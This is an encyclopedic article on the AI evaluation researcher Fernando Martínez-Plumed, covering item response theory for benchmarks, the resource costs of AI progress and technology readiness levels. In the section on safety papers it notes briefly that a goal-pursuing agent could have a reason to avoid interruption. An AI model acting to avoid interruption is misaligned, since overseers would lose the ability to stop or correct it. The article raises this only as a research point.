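# Fernando Martínez-Plumed: career and work on AI evaluation

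## Training, posts and collaborators

Fernando Martínez-Plumed is a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), in Spain. He works on AI evaluation, the study of how to measure what AI systems can do and how much people can rely on them. He has applied test theory from psychology to machine learning, tracked AI's progress with researchers in Cambridge and at the European Commission, and co-written two papers in *Nature* on when language models succeed and fail. Nearly all of this is joint work, most often with José Hernández-Orallo, one of his doctoral supervisors.

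Developers usually evaluate an AI system on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems for comparing systems. Each problem is called an instance. League tables normally show an aggregate score, the average over all instances, so a system that answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 80%.

An average of this kind is a poor guide to how a system will do on the next question. Suppose two systems both score 80% on an arithmetic benchmark in which a fifth of the sums involve very long numbers. The first gets every short sum right and every long one wrong, while the second makes its mistakes at random. The first is the better choice for short sums and the second for long ones, but only the results for each instance would show this. The average is even less useful if the next question comes from a different kind of task, because it doesn't show which abilities the benchmark required. "Rethink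 reporting of evaluation results in AI", a 2023 article in *Science* by Martínez-Plumed and 15 co-authors, addresses this problem. Its subtitle, as Hernández-Orallo gives it, is "Aggregate metrics and lack of access to results limit understanding".

### Degrees and posts

Martínez-Plumed earned all his degrees at UPV. His undated UPV staff biography, *Fernando Martínez Plumed*, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science (2009), a master's in software engineering, formal methods and information systems (2010), a postgraduate diploma in engineering business management (2011) and a doctorate in computer science (2016). He has taught subjects such as data science, machine learning and business intelligence at the university since 2011.

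His master's thesis was about a method called Newton Trees. An ordinary decision tree classifies a case by checking its features one after another. The thesis's Spanish title describes Newton Trees as trees for the "stochastic estimation of probabilities", meaning that they estimate how likely each possible class is. In *Publications*, Martínez-Plumed lists a paper on the method at a conference in Adelaide in December 2010. He wrote it with Vicent Estruch, Cèsar Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and María José Ramírez-Quintana, the last three of whom later supervised his doctorate.

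He later worked as a project officer and scientific researcher at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. The JRC gives European policymakers scientific evidence but does not set policy itself, according to Nativi (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC*. Martínez-Plumed's biographies give no start or end date for this job, but other documents narrow it down. He co-wrote the report on a JRC workshop held in July 2019. A conference speaker page, Underline's *Fernando Martínez-Plumed*, lists the JRC as his affiliation for a talk he gave in September 2020. His papers with JRC staff go back to July 2018, though co-authorship alone does not show that he was working there by then.

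His colleagues at the JRC included Emilia Gómez, Songül Tolan and Enrique Fernández-Macías. *Assessing the impact of AI on human behaviour* (Gómez, 2022) lists him among the JRC contributors to research ranging from music to the labour market. Some of this research came from HUMAINT, an interdisciplinary team whose 2021 report he co-wrote. The team grew out of a project on how machine intelligence affects human behaviour, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*. He remained a member of UPV's AI institute while holding the Commission post.

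On 10 November 2023 UPV's rector appointed him to his present rank, *Profesor Titular de Universidad*, in the Department of Computer Systems and Computation, according to BOE's *Resolución de 10 de noviembre de 2023* (2023), a notice in Spain's official gazette. The notice does not mention his previous job, so he may have been back in Valencia before then. The rank is a permanent civil-service post one step below full professor and has no settled English name. OECD's *Fernando Martínez-Plumed*, a biography on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, calls him an associate professor, while UPV's press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* (2026) calls him a senior lecturer. Both terms translate the same title. Martínez Hinarejos, a colleague in the same department, uses both for his own identical rank in *Welcome to my web page*.

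### The doctoral thesis

*Incremental and developmental perspectives for general-purpose learning systems* (Martínez-Plumed, 2017) summarises the doctoral dissertation of the same name, which Martínez-Plumed completed in April 2016. The dissertation began from the complaint that AI researchers in the mid-2010s had systems that did one thing very well but had made much less progress on systems that could handle a variety of problems. Part of it is about building more general learning systems, and part is about testing them.

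The main system, gErl, is for inductive programming, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns readable programs from examples. The user gives gErl examples of the right behaviour and a set of operators, which are small functions that turn one rule into another. To learn a program that returns the last item of a list, for instance, the user might write one operator that replaces a particular item with a variable, and another that drops the first item and applies the same rule to the rest. The user can write new operators for each problem, whereas similar systems usually have built-in ones that suit only some kinds of data.

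This freedom makes it harder to guide the search through the many rules a learner could try. Designers normally use heuristics, or rules of thumb, suited to the operators they have built in. The gErl designers could not do this because they did not know which operators a user would write. Instead, they treated the search as a series of decisions and had the system learn to make them through reinforcement learning, or trial and reward.

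gErl keeps one store of rules and another of programs. At each step, the reinforcement learning module chooses a rule and an operator to apply to it. The system applies the operator, adds the results to the stores, and uses the experience to improve later choices. It can also reuse what it learned on one problem to speed up its work on another, which is the subject of two of the papers from 2013.

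Martínez-Plumed reports that gErl could solve a wide range of problems, including ones that need recursion (a rule that calls itself) and several IQ tests. He describes the experiments as illustrative, and they are better evidence of gErl's flexibility than of its performance. Some of the credit also belongs to whoever writes the operators, because supplying good ones is part of solving the problem.

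A system that keeps learning from one task to the next eventually runs short of memory and time, so the thesis also deals with what such a system should keep. Its method combines an inductive engine, which proposes rules from examples, with a deductive engine, which works out what follows from the rules the system already holds. Together they let the system check whether a new rule is redundant, irrelevant or in conflict with older ones, and whether it can build on them. The system arranges its rules in a hierarchy by coverage (roughly, how much each one accounts for) and uses measures from information theory to assess how useful each one is. It can then promote a useful rule into its consolidated knowledge, demote a rule that later evidence undermines, or forget a rule. The method doesn't depend on gErl and is meant to work with any learner that produces rules.

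The rest of the thesis is closer to his later work. With Hernández-Orallo, Ute Schmid, Michael Siebers and David Dowe, he reviewed more than 30 papers about computer programs that attempt intelligence tests. The programs had quite different purposes, and their designers had systematically ignored earlier work and specialised in their own tasks. As a result, researchers were missing the chance to find out what it means for a program to pass such a test. The reviewers wanted benchmarks with more general classes of problems.

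He then gave gErl three kinds of test item: odd-one-out problems, Raven's Progressive Matrices (in which the test taker completes a pattern of figures) and Thurstone's letter series (in which the test taker continues a sequence of letters). gErl did relatively well, although it was not designed for intelligence tests. Martínez-Plumed's aim was to learn which mental operations each item required, rather than to get a high score. He could do this because gErl's rules and operators are readable, and he concluded that harder items need more advanced operations. He considered it misleading simply to compare the scores of humans and machines. In the thesis, he argues more generally that systems built for one task should be tested on that task and general systems on their abilities.

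### The Valencia group and Cambridge

The three supervisors belonged to a group at UPV called Data Mining and Inductive Programming (DMIP), and the thesis clearly reflects their interests. Ramírez-Quintana contributed the programming side. According to VRAIN's *2022 Annual Report* (2022), she helped to start the line of research behind the group in 1997, to extend inductive logic programming, which learns rules in formal logic, to other kinds of programming language. gErl, which learns programs in a functional language, clearly follows from that work.

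Hernández-Orallo brought the interest in measurement. His research centres on evaluating intelligent systems, both natural and artificial, and he set out his approach in the book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). Ferri's contribution is harder to separate from that of the others, but he co-authored much of Martínez-Plumed's applied data science, including work on cycling networks, fairness and the automation of data preparation. The four have published together since 2010 and continued to do so long after Martínez-Plumed's doctorate. In 2024 they co-authored a paper on the reliability of few-shot inference, in which a language model works from a handful of examples.

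From 2018 Martínez-Plumed wrote papers with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin, of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and with Lucy Cheke, who works with Hernández-Orallo at the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Lorenzo Pacchiardi, another of Hernández-Orallo's colleagues there, became a co-author in 2025. Hernández-Orallo is director of research at the Leverhulme Centre and is on partial leave from his chair in Valencia. Martínez-Plumed's UPV and OECD biographies mention no post or visit at Cambridge, so co-authorship is the only link to the university that these biographies and his publication list support.

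### Data science outside evaluation

Martínez-Plumed has also worked on data science for public bodies. The best-known example is SALER, an early-warning system to detect and prevent corruption in the Generalitat Valenciana, the regional government. He presented it at a workshop in Dublin in September 2018 with Juan Carlos Casamayor, Ferri, Jon Ander Gómez and Eduardo Vendrell. That November he gave a talk on it to users of the R programming language in Murcia, and he was also the first author of a paper on its computing structure for a congress on state reform in Guadalajara, Mexico.

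Martínez-Plumed also helped reassess CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, which divides a data project into six phases, from understanding the business problem to putting a model into use. He and seven co-authors, including his three supervisors and Peter Flach, published the reassessment in 2020 as "CRISP-DM Twenty Years Later". Its subtitle, "From Data Mining Processes to Data Science Trajectories", indicates a move away from a single standard process towards the different routes that projects take. The article followed earlier work by most of the same people, who in 2016 and 2017 proposed CASP-DM, an extension that accounts for the context in which people use a model.

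He has also written about teaching, including two papers with Hernández-Orallo on training data scientists through projects. More recent papers, some with transport researchers, are about self-driving cars.

### Present role

Martínez-Plumed does his research at the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (VRAIN), part of UPV. The Valencian government established the institute in its present form in June 2021, through a merger of two of the university's research units. One, founded in 2019, was already called VRAIN, so he could belong to VRAIN before 2021. The other specialised in methods for producing software. In 2022 the institute had 119 members, 81 of them with doctorates, and worked on subjects including machine translation, cryptography and automated planning.

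He also sits on the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. The group's purpose, according to the OECD's *AI Futures*, is to study how AI might develop and help governments prepare policies in advance. According to his OECD biography, he has published more than 80 scientific articles, sits on the editorial board of the *Machine Learning Journal* and has received a best young researcher award from the European Commission. His conference prizes include the best paper award at the 2016 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, for a paper on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing.

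The same biography states that he played "a key role in the development and review of the EU's AI act", but does not describe the role. His publication list only partly supports this claim. In 2025, the year after the EU adopted the Act, he co-wrote two JRC reports on how to categorise general-purpose AI models. These reports are relevant to how the Commission applies the Act rather than to its drafting. Two earlier JRC reports, from 2020 and 2021, proposed a definition of AI while the Commission was preparing the law, but their stated purpose was to map the AI landscape.

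On 10 November 2026 UPV presented its annual research prizes, 44 awards to 79 people. Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo, Yael Moros-Daval and Behzad Mehrbakhsh shared one of the prizes for papers in *Nature* (VRAIN, 2026). The announcement does not name the paper, but it is almost certainly the April 2026 one on predicting whether a language model will succeed at a new task, because all four are among its authors and Mehrbakhsh did not work on the group's earlier *Nature* paper of 2024.

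## Measuring the difficulty of test problems

Psychologists measure human ability with sets of graded problems, and AI researchers have tried their programs on the same problems. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, surveyed about thirty of these programs. Martínez-Plumed summarised the review in his thesis, and it appeared in full in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. The earliest programs date from 1963, when Evans wrote one for geometric analogies and Simon and Kotovsky wrote one for letter series. Half of the papers had come out since 2011. The newer programs included Spaun, a brain model with 2.5 million simulated neurons that did about as well as some humans on certain questions.

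A high score did not show general intelligence, because very few of the programs attempted more than one kind of test. Their designers also tended to build part or most of the solution into the program. A short test is informative about a person because someone who is good at number series is usually good at other reasoning problems too, but a program written for number series may be able to do nothing else.

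Testing a program on several kinds of problem at once is only a partial remedy, because a designer could write a specialised solver for each kind and add a small program that sends each problem to the right solver. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this the "big switch" approach. They proposed replacing fixed collections of problems with generators that produce new ones, and combining existing kinds of problem into new kinds. They acknowledged that they might disagree with one another about the value of intelligence tests for AI. One of them, David Dowe, had set out with Sanghi in 2003 to show how easily an unintelligent machine could pass such tests.

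Some of the programs' designers had also tried to explain why one problem is harder than another, for example by the number of elements a solver must combine. Such explanations require a theory of the task, but item response theory (IRT), the method from educational testing, can estimate difficulty from a table of results alone.

### Item response theory

The table has a row for each test taker and a column for each test problem, or item, and its cells record right and wrong answers. The basic model gives the probability P that a particular test taker answers a particular item correctly:

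P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The test taker has a single number, the ability θ. Each item has three:

- **Difficulty (b)** is on the same scale as ability. If guessing is impossible, a test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success.
- **Discrimination (a)** is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty.
- **Guessing (c)** is the chance of success for a test taker with extremely low ability.

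A multiple-choice question with four options has c = 0.25. If a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the formula gives a success rate of about 76% for a system of ability 1, where a(θ − b) is 0.75, and about 49% for a system of ability 0, where a(θ − b) is −0.75. If the discrimination a were 4, the rates would be about 91% and 34%, so the question would separate the two systems much better. With a negative discrimination, the curve slopes downwards, and more able systems do worse on the item than less able ones.

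Researchers often use simpler versions. The two-parameter model sets c to zero, and the one-parameter model also gives every item the same discrimination.

In practice, nobody knows the abilities or the item parameters in advance. A standard procedure, Birnbaum's method, starts with rough estimates of ability, such as each test taker's number of correct answers, and finds the item parameters that best fit the table. It then holds those parameters fixed, re-estimates the abilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. Each estimate therefore depends on all the others, because difficult items are those that only able test takers solve, and ability is estimated from success on difficult items.

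### Classifiers as test takers

Prudêncio, Hernández-Orallo and Adolfo Martínez-Usó tried IRT on machine learning in a 2015 workshop paper, but with only one technique. A year later, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues extended the idea to a varied group of techniques in their prize-winning conference paper, *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*. Their test takers were classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, and their items were the individual cases in a dataset. They used 128 classifiers from 15 families, many of them versions of the same technique with different settings. They also included seven artificial classifiers, among them one that was always right, one that was always wrong and three that guessed at random.

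The researchers ran the experiment on eight real datasets and on Cassini, an artificial dataset of 200 points in three classes. They had added noise to 10% of its points. IRT gave a negative discrimination to 20 points, exactly the noisy ones. The likely reason is that a good classifier learns the pattern of the surrounding points and predicts the label a corrupted point should have, which counts as an error. A poor classifier sometimes predicts the false label by accident.

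Real data are harder to interpret. In a dataset of 270 heart patients, to which the researchers had added no noise, the cases with negative discrimination usually lay among patients of the opposite class. Some may have had wrong labels, and others may have been unusual patients. Negative discrimination is a good reason to check a label but does not prove that the label is wrong.

The cases with negative discrimination also led the model to give many classifiers a higher ability than the one that was always right. That classifier had matched even the false labels, which otherwise only weak classifiers tended to do, so the model lowered its estimated ability. When the researchers removed these cases, the perfect classifier ranked first and the one that was always wrong ranked last. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues decided that the original result was reasonable, since a real system with a perfect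 score on noisy data has probably overfitted or cheated.

The guessing parameter, c, did not keep the meaning it has in human tests. Its values for the four Cassini points examined in the paper ranged from almost 0 to 0.71, although values near a third might be expected with three classes. The authors concluded that in this setting c only helps the curve fit the data.

They also plotted each classifier's accuracy against the difficulty of the cases. On the heart data, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar known cases, was the best of nine at low and medium difficulties but the second worst at high ones. Its overall accuracy of 93% does not show this change in rank. However, the hardest group held only 17% of the cases, fewer than 50 patients, so the ranking there is rather uncertain.

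*Item response theory in AI* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues, 2019), a longer journal article by the same four researchers, compares the IRT parameters with existing measures of how hard a case is. It also develops the plots, called classifier characteristic curves, as a way to compare classifiers.

### Games that tell systems apart

The same method works when the items are whole tasks. In *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks* (2020), Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied the two-parameter model to two collections of video games. For the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of Atari 2600 games, they gathered published results for about 40 learning techniques and counted a score at or above human level as a success. For the General Video Game AI competition, they used 23 programs from the 2015 contest, each of which had played five levels of 49 games five times.

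Of the 41 Atari games that could be analysed, 37 had positive discrimination. Asterix, Frostbite and Star Gunner separated the techniques most sharply. On the fitted curve for Asterix, a technique of ability 0.30 has about a 5% chance of reaching human level and one of ability 0.40 about 95%. With only 40 or so techniques, such a steep curve may only reflect that the stronger ones in this group all passed and the weaker ones all failed. Robotank had the lowest positive discrimination, so success at it is weak evidence of a technique's ability.

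Tennis, Venture, Centipede and Video Pinball had negative discrimination. Tennis was also the hardest game by its b value. An agent has to play quite elaborately before it wins any points in Tennis, but it can avoid heavy losses by never serving. The authors suggest that this is why weaker techniques sometimes did better.

The competition results also show that a difficulty estimate can be misleading on its own. One level of a game called Ice and Fire had a difficulty of 84.5, while the programs' abilities ranged from roughly −3 to 3. Its discrimination was only 0.04. At these values, weak and strong programs alike have a few per cent chance of winning. The high difficulty shows only that wins were rare and had little to do with ability.

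The paper's main new idea is generality, a measure of whether a system is consistently good at easy problems before it succeeds at hard ones. A pocket calculator fails at numbers too long for its display, but people still consider it a general tool for multiplication. They would not say this of a calculator that could multiply only even numbers. To capture the difference, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo sort problems into groups of similar difficulty, calculate how much a system's results vary within each group, and take the inverse of the total:

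γ = 1 / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₕ²)

Here γ is generality and each σ² is the variance of the system's results in one difficulty group. Suppose there are two easy games and two hard ones. A system that scores 1 on both easy games and 0 on both hard ones has no variance in either group, so its generality is infinite. A system that scores 1 on one game of each kind and 0 on the other has the same average score, but its variance is 0.25 in each group and its generality is 2.

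Generality is how steeply a system's success falls as items get harder. It is the counterpart of discrimination, which is how steeply success on an item rises with the ability of the systems. Generality is separate from ability, because even a system that solves only the easiest problems can have infinite generality. Its value depends on how many difficulty groups the researcher chooses, which matters in a benchmark with only a few dozen games.

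### Predicting difficulty from features

IRT cannot estimate the difficulty of a new problem until a set of systems has attempted it. In *When AI Difficulty is Easy* (2022), Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues tried to remove this limitation. They calculated difficulties for the instances in a benchmark, then trained an ordinary regression model to predict them from the instances' features, such as measurements, pixels or text. The model can estimate the difficulty of a new instance without running any of the original systems.

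They tested this on 18 benchmarks, from medical diagnosis to automated theorem proving, using results from 10 to 2,310 systems per benchmark. Their main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of difficulty is perfect and 0 if it is no better than chance. They judged the results good on 15 of the 18 benchmarks.

| Type of benchmark | Rank correlation with the best regression model |
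|---|---|
| 12 benchmarks with tables of features | 0.65 to 0.90, average 0.79 |
| Images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, UMIST | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| Images: CIFAR-10 | 0.12 |
| Text: IMDb and SST-2 film reviews | 0.18 and 0.01 |

The method predicted the order of difficulty better than the exact values. On the diabetes benchmark the correlation was 0.73, but the typical error was only 14% smaller than the spread of the difficulties. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues could not explain the failure on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They linked the failure on film reviews to the small number of examples, fewer than 900 in each set. These failures matter because people most often use modern AI on natural photographs and ordinary text, where the method did worst.

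The researchers recommended the one-parameter model because a simpler measure, the share of systems that fail an instance, gave an average correlation of only 0.65 on the 12 benchmarks with feature tables. The IRT scale is probably easier for a regression model to learn. The advantage cannot come from a better ranking of the instances, because when every item has the same discrimination and every system has attempted every item, IRT difficulty depends only on how many systems succeed, and both measures put the instances in the same order.

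Predicted difficulties can help explain a failure. If a capable system suddenly fails on a batch of easy instances, the data may have changed or somebody may be attacking the system. If it succeeds on hard instances but fails on easy ones, it may be relying on an accidental clue in the data.

### Dependence on the systems tested

The main objection to all this work is that IRT measures systems and problems only relative to one another. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point, usually at or near the average of the systems in the study. If stronger systems replace the weaker ones, a system that remains in the study gets a lower ability score even though it has not changed.

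As AI systems improve, more test items also become useless, because IRT cannot estimate the difficulty of an item that every system passes or every system fails. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had to leave games like this out of their Atari analysis. This is a much smaller problem in schools, where test takers change slowly.

Martínez-Plumed and his co-authors have acknowledged since their 2016 paper that difficulty estimates depend on the systems tested. That paper also describes this as an advantage for somebody choosing among common techniques, who wants to compare exactly those techniques. *Item Response Theory for NLP* (2024), a conference tutorial, treats the dependence as a critical problem of circularity, especially in adversarial testing, where researchers select problems because existing systems fail them. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive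 power* (2026), by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, with Martínez-Plumed as third author, makes the strongest objection, that IRT parameters depend heavily on the systems and benchmarks in the study and quickly go out of date. It instead uses written scales to rate what each problem demands. The objection also applies to the 2022 regression method, which learns to predict difficulties that came from a particular set of systems.

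The objection is much weaker when the question concerns one dataset and one set of systems, as in checking labels. For example, nessie, a software library for finding labelling errors, flags instances with negative discrimination. Researchers also use IRT to choose test material. In *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity*, Pereira, de Queiroz and colleagues (2025) treated whole datasets as items, to analyse how complex they are and help researchers select benchmarks. The 2016 paper had left this idea for later. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) describes a way to divide data between training and testing according to each instance's difficulty, discrimination and guessing values, instead of at random.

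The IRT curve is also useful without a population of systems. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to propensities, tendencies such as risk aversion. In the ordinary model more ability always helps, but a system can be too cautious for a task as well as too reckless. The paper therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only between a lower and an upper limit. A language model sets these limits for each item from a written rubric, so the estimate for one system does not depend on how others perform. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than either alone.

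## Tracking AI progress for Cambridge and the European Commission

Item response theory can show how well a system handles easy and hard problems, but not what that performance cost. A company that doubles its computing bill to gain one percentage point on a benchmark has made progress by the usual measure, although few customers would pay for the improvement. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) proposed that researchers count such costs alongside performance. Martínez-Plumed's co-authors included Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, Hernández-Orallo in Valencia, and Miles Brundage and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford.

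### The neglected costs

The paper lists eight resources that an AI system may need: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human labour ("manipulation" in the paper), computation, network facilities and time. These categories can overlap. Labelled photographs, for example, are partly data and partly the work of the people who labelled them.

A user who can put a price on everything can reduce the list to a single number:

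U = B(ψ) − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₈)

Here ψ is the system's performance, B(ψ) is the value of that performance to the user, and each C is the cost of one resource. The result varies by user. A large technology company may gain a lot from a small speed-up that needs far more computing, while a start-up may have no use for it.

Users who disagree about prices can still compare systems using the Pareto front, the set of systems that no other system beats on every measure. Suppose system A is right 90% of the time and costs €10 to run, B is right 85% of the time and costs €2, and C is right 80% of the time and costs €5. A and B are on the front, but C is not, because B is more accurate and cheaper. The choice between A and B depends on the user. On this view, matching an old score with much less data is as much an advance as setting a new record. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also saw value in methods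 slightly behind the front if they differ greatly from the dominant ones, since researchers may need an alternative when progress stalls.

Some costs arise once and others with every user. If a speech recogniser costs €1 million to develop and €50 to adapt to each speaker's voice, the total for 100,000 speakers is €6 million, €5 million of it for adaptation. It would be worth spending considerably more on development to get a recogniser that works for everybody without adaptation. A project can also burden people outside it. Companies that replaced call-centre staff with phone menus and voice recognition saved on wages, but their customers lost time and became frustrated.

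One of the paper's two case studies covers five versions of DeepMind's game-playing programs, from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaZero. The researchers compared them on playing strength, computing and human input. Because the programs ran on different chips, the researchers converted the hardware to a common unit. They counted one second-generation TPU, a Google chip for AI, as equal to three first-generation TPUs, 36 graphics processors or 180 ordinary processors. They measured human input by the rating of the players each program had learned from.

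AlphaGo Zero played better than AlphaGo Fan, needed less computing and learned from no human games, so AlphaGo Fan dropped off the front, leaving only AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee. AlphaZero was not on the front either, although the researchers considered it a breakthrough. They explained this by its generality, since it could learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. The explanation is reasonable, but the comparison leaves out generality, which is not one of the eight resources. It would count only by reducing the work needed to adapt the program to another game, which the researchers did not include.

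Missing information was a bigger obstacle. The other case study covers 20 systems that play Atari games. None of the papers on these systems gave hardware costs, and only three fully reported computation, so the researchers had to make rough estimates for much of it.

### Energy per prediction

*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021; revised journal version 2023) estimates how much energy a model needs for one prediction. Most earlier studies had looked at training, but developers train a model once and users may then run it millions of times. The paper cites an estimate that inference, the running of a trained model, accounts for up to 90% of the total cost.

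The researchers collected the number of arithmetic operations each model needs to process one input and divided it by the number of operations Nvidia's chips could perform with one joule of energy. They calculated the chips' efficiency from peak speed and rated power, which is good enough to show a trend but probably overstates efficiency for most real workloads.

Their results for ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, include these three models:

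| Model | Year | Correct labels | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 56.5% | 1.42 billion |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 2019 | 79.1% | 1.40 billion |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 2021 | 90.2% | 1,040 billion |

The most accurate model of 2021 needed about 730 times as many operations as AlexNet, but a 2019 model was far more accurate than AlexNet with the same number of operations. Desislavov and colleagues concluded that energy per prediction grows exponentially for record-breaking models but can stay low for users who wait a year or two for an efficient version. They acknowledge that total consumption may still rise steeply as more people use AI.

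The study is less useful for estimating the energy use of current chatbots. For language models, it counted the operations needed to process one text of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), about the length of a short email. A chatbot runs its model again for each token it writes, and many now write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### Systems and their safety problems

The collaboration with Cambridge also led to two papers on AI safety, both with Hernández-Orallo, Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh. "Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics", on the properties of a system that matter for its safety, was a runner-up for best paper at a workshop in Honolulu in January 2019. "AI Paradigms and AI Safety" appeared at the 2020 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, with Jess Whittlestone as a fifth author. Martínez-Plumed gives its subtitle as "Mapping Artefacts and Techniques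 to Safety Issues".

Such a map is useful because a safety problem may be serious for one kind of system and trivial for another. For instance, a program that answers one question and stops is easy to interrupt, but an agent that pursues a goal over many steps could have a reason to avoid interruption. The 2018 paper on neglected costs argues that if a system achieves a powerful capability with very few resources, malicious actors can obtain it too, so a chart of performance against resources used could give early warning of the danger.

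### Technology readiness levels

The European Commission wanted to know which AI technologies were ready for use outside the laboratory. In December 2018 it launched AI Watch, a service that the JRC developed to monitor AI in Europe. *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) rated twelve technologies for AI Watch by technology readiness level (TRL), a scale that NASA had introduced for space projects. The scale runs from 1, where researchers have only observed the basic principles, to 9, where a system has worked successfully in real use. Levels 1 to 4 cover laboratory work, 5 and 6 cover tests in realistic conditions, and 7 to 9 cover real operation.

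Martínez-Plumed and colleagues mainly argued that a technology has no single technology readiness level (TRL), because readiness depends on how general the system must be. Robot vacuum cleaners are at TRL 9. Robots that must also handle household objects, for example to fold laundry, were at TRL 3 in 2020, and a robot that could do most of the cleaning in a home was at TRL 1. A developer can therefore reach a high level by choosing a narrower task. The team warned that research funders encourage this when they ask applicants to reach a particular TRL.

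To rate a technology, the researchers first divided it into levels of generality, each of which includes the ones below it. They then rated each level by the highest TRL that any company or research team had reached, rather than the average, because competitors copy digital technology quickly. A panel of experts checked the ratings, and the researchers gave a range where the evidence was unclear or the experts disagreed.

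The report describes the panel as independent, but 14 of its 16 members worked at UPV or the Commission, as the authors did. Those 14 included Ferri and Ramírez-Quintana, two of Martínez-Plumed's doctoral supervisors. The authors recommended a larger and broader group.

Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies*, updated the ratings and added four technologies, including large language and multimodal models. Three of the technologies show how the method works:

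| Technology | What the system must do | TRL in 2020 | TRL in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Assist a driver who stays in charge (levels 0 to 2) | 9 | 9 |
| | Drive, with a person ready to take over (level 3) | 5 to 8 | 5 to 9 |
| | Drive without human help in set conditions (level 4) | 5 to 7 | 4 to 7 |
| | Drive without human help anywhere (level 5) | 1 to 3 | Very low |
| Machine translation | Translate roughly, without human help | 9 | 9 |
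| | Translate well in restricted subjects | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| | Translate well in any subject | 1 | 1 |
| Language and multimodal models | Perform a wide range of language tasks | Not rated | High |
| | Work with images, sound and other data | Not rated | 3 to 5 |
| | Reason and use common sense | Not rated | 1 to 3 |

Some of these ratings were uncertain even when they were published. For level 3 cars, the 2020 report gives TRL 8 in the text but 5 to 7 in the chart caption.

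Driverless cars have since gone well beyond the 2022 rating. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wrote then that there were no commercial level 4 systems. Waymo now runs a commercial taxi service with driverless cars in several US cities, which is TRL 9 for level 4, though only where Waymo operates. In October 2023, California suspended its rival Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The 2020 report's definition of TRL 9 allows for such setbacks, since general use may reveal safety problems that force developers to withdraw a system and reconsider its level.

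The low ratings for language technology are also out of date. Commercial models now reason through long problems in mathematics and programming, which is far beyond TRL 3. The translation ratings were already doubtful in 2022. In the translation chapter, which they hardly changed from the first edition, the authors called high-quality translation in any subject a "utopia" in the short or medium term. But in the new chapter on language models, they wrote that GPT-3 could translate, summarise and write essays almost as a human would. The method makes this kind of inconsistency likely because it rates each technology separately, while a single general model can improve several at once.

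### Forecasts and timelines

The readiness studies are the closest Martínez-Plumed's work on AI progress comes to forecasting. *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels*, the 2021 journal version, identifies the depth, breadth and timelines of AI's effects as the main unanswered questions. In the 2020 report, Martínez-Plumed and his coauthors acknowledged that "we are still terribly bad at predicting" which capabilities and products will arrive, even in the short term. They also avoided the term "human-level machine intelligence", arguing that nobody can properly evaluate it.

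They explained how to read the charts instead of giving dates. If readiness falls only gradually as the task becomes more general, the basic ideas probably exist and progress may be smooth. A sudden drop suggests that researchers still need a discovery. On this basis, they considered self-driving cars and facial recognition promising, and expert systems and home-cleaning robots less so.

They applied this most fully to virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Assistants that answer spoken questions on many subjects had risen from TRL 1–3 in the 1990s to TRL 3–7 in the 2000s and TRL 7–9 by 2020. Assistants that could discuss anything and anticipate a user's needs were still at TRL 1–3. They thought these more capable assistants might advance rapidly, because companies were investing heavily and people already used simpler ones widely. This has largely happened with today's chatbots, at least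 for open-ended conversation.

They were more cautious about software that could learn almost any office task from a few demonstrations. They rated it at TRL 2 and did not expect it to reach TRL 9 in the near future, partly because researchers had already worked on the problem for decades. They were right that learning from demonstrations would be hard, but AI agents built on language models now do much of the programming work they had in mind, usually from written instructions instead.

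The 2020 report covers the readiness of a technology rather than its adoption. It leaves out a system's price, regulation, public acceptance and labour market conditions, all of which affect how soon a working technology changes people's lives.

### Jobs and benchmark research

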